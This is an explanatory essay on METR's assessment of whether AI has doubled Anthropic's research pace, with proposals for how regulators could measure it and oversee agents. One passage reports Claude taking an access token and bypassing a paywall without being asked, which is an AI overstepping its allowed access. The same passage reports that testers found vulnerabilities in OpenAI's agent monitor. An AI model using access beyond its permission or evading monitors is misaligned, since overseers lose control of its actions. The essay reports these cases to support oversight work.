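| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval: 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |

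METR gave two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are beginning to saturate it.

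METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but it was less sure how much AI contributed. One researcher described trying far more ideas now that each no longer takes a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the METR team was not unanimous about the doubled pace and that Anthropic's staff disagreed on AI's share of the speedup.

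Readers can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR could state its conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had seen. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against sharing it with a government body that can keep it confidential.

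Because readers can't see the evidence, METR's assessment is expert testimony. It deserves more weight than a staff poll, since METR compared many internal records and had no product to sell, but less than a result that others could reproduce.

### How fast is twice as fast?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses the threshold when its models improve, or when it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

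A staff survey can't directly measure how much AI speeds up a company's research progress, because research needs computing power as well as people. Estimating that progress requires converting staff productivity gains into company-wide gains, and published conversions vary greatly.

| Source | Staff uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Kwa, using a formula of Greenblatt's | 3.5x |
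| Redwood Research, April 2026 | about 5x |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | about 8x |
| Cotra, November 2026 | about 10x |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40x |

Anthropic's figure comes from its statement that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the 4x uplift it was seeing. Kwa's comes from assuming that progress grows with staff uplift to the power of 0.55. Under Kwa's formula, the 4x uplift that staff reported in April would already have more than doubled progress.

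Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. Computing power supplies part of a model's improvement, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers and computing power contribute about equally to better algorithms, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including reading and thinking, which is far more than having ten assistants.

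Cotra notes that her 10x estimate fits informal reports of about 12x from Anthropic's staff. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because both numbers are rough. METR treated the 12x as very loose evidence because it came from Slack polls in which people voted with emoji about their own work. Cotra's 10x could easily be 5x or 20x if her assumptions about computing power are somewhat off.

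### What a model can do and what it already does

People also treat how much work staff delegate to a model as evidence about its safety. This can mislead a safety team about what the model can do, because staff often delegate more or less than its ability justifies. A regulator who judges the model's ability by how much staff delegate will be needlessly reassured when they are too cautious and needlessly alarmed when they trust it too much.

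Delegation is much better evidence of exposure, meaning how much unsupervised work and access AI already has, than of ability. If an agent holds the password to a company's payment system, the company is exposed to its mistakes, however capable the agent is and whether or not staff were wise to trust it.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents that staff worked with interactively logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even a non-technical employee would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week if that output doubled again. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, so the company's safety now depends partly on how well those tools work.

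An agent's access can matter more than the number of hours it works. Bot Mutiny reports that during an internal statistics project, Claude obtained an access token and bypassed a paywall, without being asked, to collect Georgia's vote counts. No voter records were involved, but the project would have looked routine in a count of agent-hours. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems.

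Capability and exposure call for different responses. If a model is capable but has little access, a safety team can test it further before widening that access. If a mediocre model has a lot of access, the team should remove some permissions or add checks, because better tests of its ability will not help. A company that knows only that "staff use AI for most of their work" can't tell which situation it is in.

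### Who gains from which answer

AI companies and their staff have reasons to prefer answers that show fast progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR visited, according to the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Investors may value a company more if it builds its next product twice as fast. Tom's Hardware made a similar point about Anthropic's code figures, which were unaudited and which Anthropic published days after filing for the sale. Employees who hold shares also benefit when investors value the company more, and people who chose to work at an AI company probably already believed in its models.

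A safety threshold creates the opposite incentive, because a company that admits to crossing it takes on obligations. Anthropic's August risk report shows how much the wording can matter. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold.

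A company could influence the result without lying, because it picks the starting period, the benchmarks and the models to include. METR's own range of 1.1x to 2.9x shows how far such choices can move the result. Other measures are no harder to game. If a regulator limited how long agents could run without approval, a company could have its agents request approval every ten minutes from staff who no longer read the requests. If the regulator used merged code as the measure, staff could write longer programs.

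Outside reviewers also have incentives. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

### Steps for a regulator or safety team

A regulator that wants to require outside supervision of any company where AI has doubled the speed of research must first define how to measure that speed. The speedup can differ by a factor of four or more depending on whether it is measured by how fast the company's best models improve, how fast its staff work or how much code they write. The regulator should choose one measure, set a baseline period, and publish the formula for converting any other measure into it.

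Staff surveys should include questions about value as well as speed. METR's survey of 349 technical workers showed that the two can differ greatly. Good starting points are Greenblatt's question about working hours and OpenAI's question to its staff about how much of their team they would give up to keep their agents. METR also recommended more finely graded answer options, which would let an employee who thinks a model could do 15% of a researcher's job say so instead of choosing between "yes" and "no".

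Managers should answer too, as Greenblatt suggested, because they see whether a team finishes more projects, while an individual mostly sees their own tasks. Managers may also want to justify what they spent on AI, so their answers should be reported separately rather than averaged with everyone else's. The sample has to be large enough to include the minority who see something new, and the company should list missing answers as missing and publish the full range of responses. An outside body could collect the answers anonymously to make it easier for staff to give unwelcome ones.

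A company can track capability by rerunning a saved set of past delegated tasks on each new model. To track exposure, it should log everything staff delegate, including what each agent had permission to do and whether a person reviewed the outcome.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 such measures. Its central idea is the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by giving people more time and better tools for checking. The paper recommends that companies tracking this gap start with three measures that are fairly easy to collect: how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and what agents have permission to do. Tracking incidents in which AI subverts controls takes more effort,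 and reviewing how well past oversight worked takes the most. The paper also recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals, which would address McCandlish's worry about rivals.

Anthropic proposed a smaller set in September 2026, covering AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the division of computing power. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. But midway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between safety and capabilities, so outsiders have not yet verified that item.

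At least one test should not depend on anyone's opinion. Chan and colleagues suggest experiments that assign AI at random, but these are difficult because developers refuse to work without it. An easier test of oversight is to plant known mistakes in agents' work and count how many the reviewers catch. If they miss 10 out of 50, the true miss rate is probably between 11% and 33%, which is precise enough to show that agents should not change critical systems based on that review alone.

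The regulator should also state, before it sees any results, which result would change its decision. It can derive the cut-off from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If an unnecessary response costs C and failing to respond to a real doubling costs L, it should act when the probability of a doubling is above

C / (C + L)

If failing to respond to a doubling in pace would do four times as much harm as responding unnecessarily, the regulator should act when the probability of a doubling reaches 20%. In METR's main benchmark analysis, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This implies a roughly 40% chance that the pace had more than doubled, counting only the uncertainty in the scores. A regulator with that rule would have acted in November, while one that considered the two mistakes equally harmful would have waited. Both could have defended their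 decisions because they had set their rules in advance.

The rule should also set a date for the next measurement. Anthropic's staff reported about 4x in April and about 12x in October. Even if both figures are badly inflated, a company that reports once a year could miss most of a change that large.
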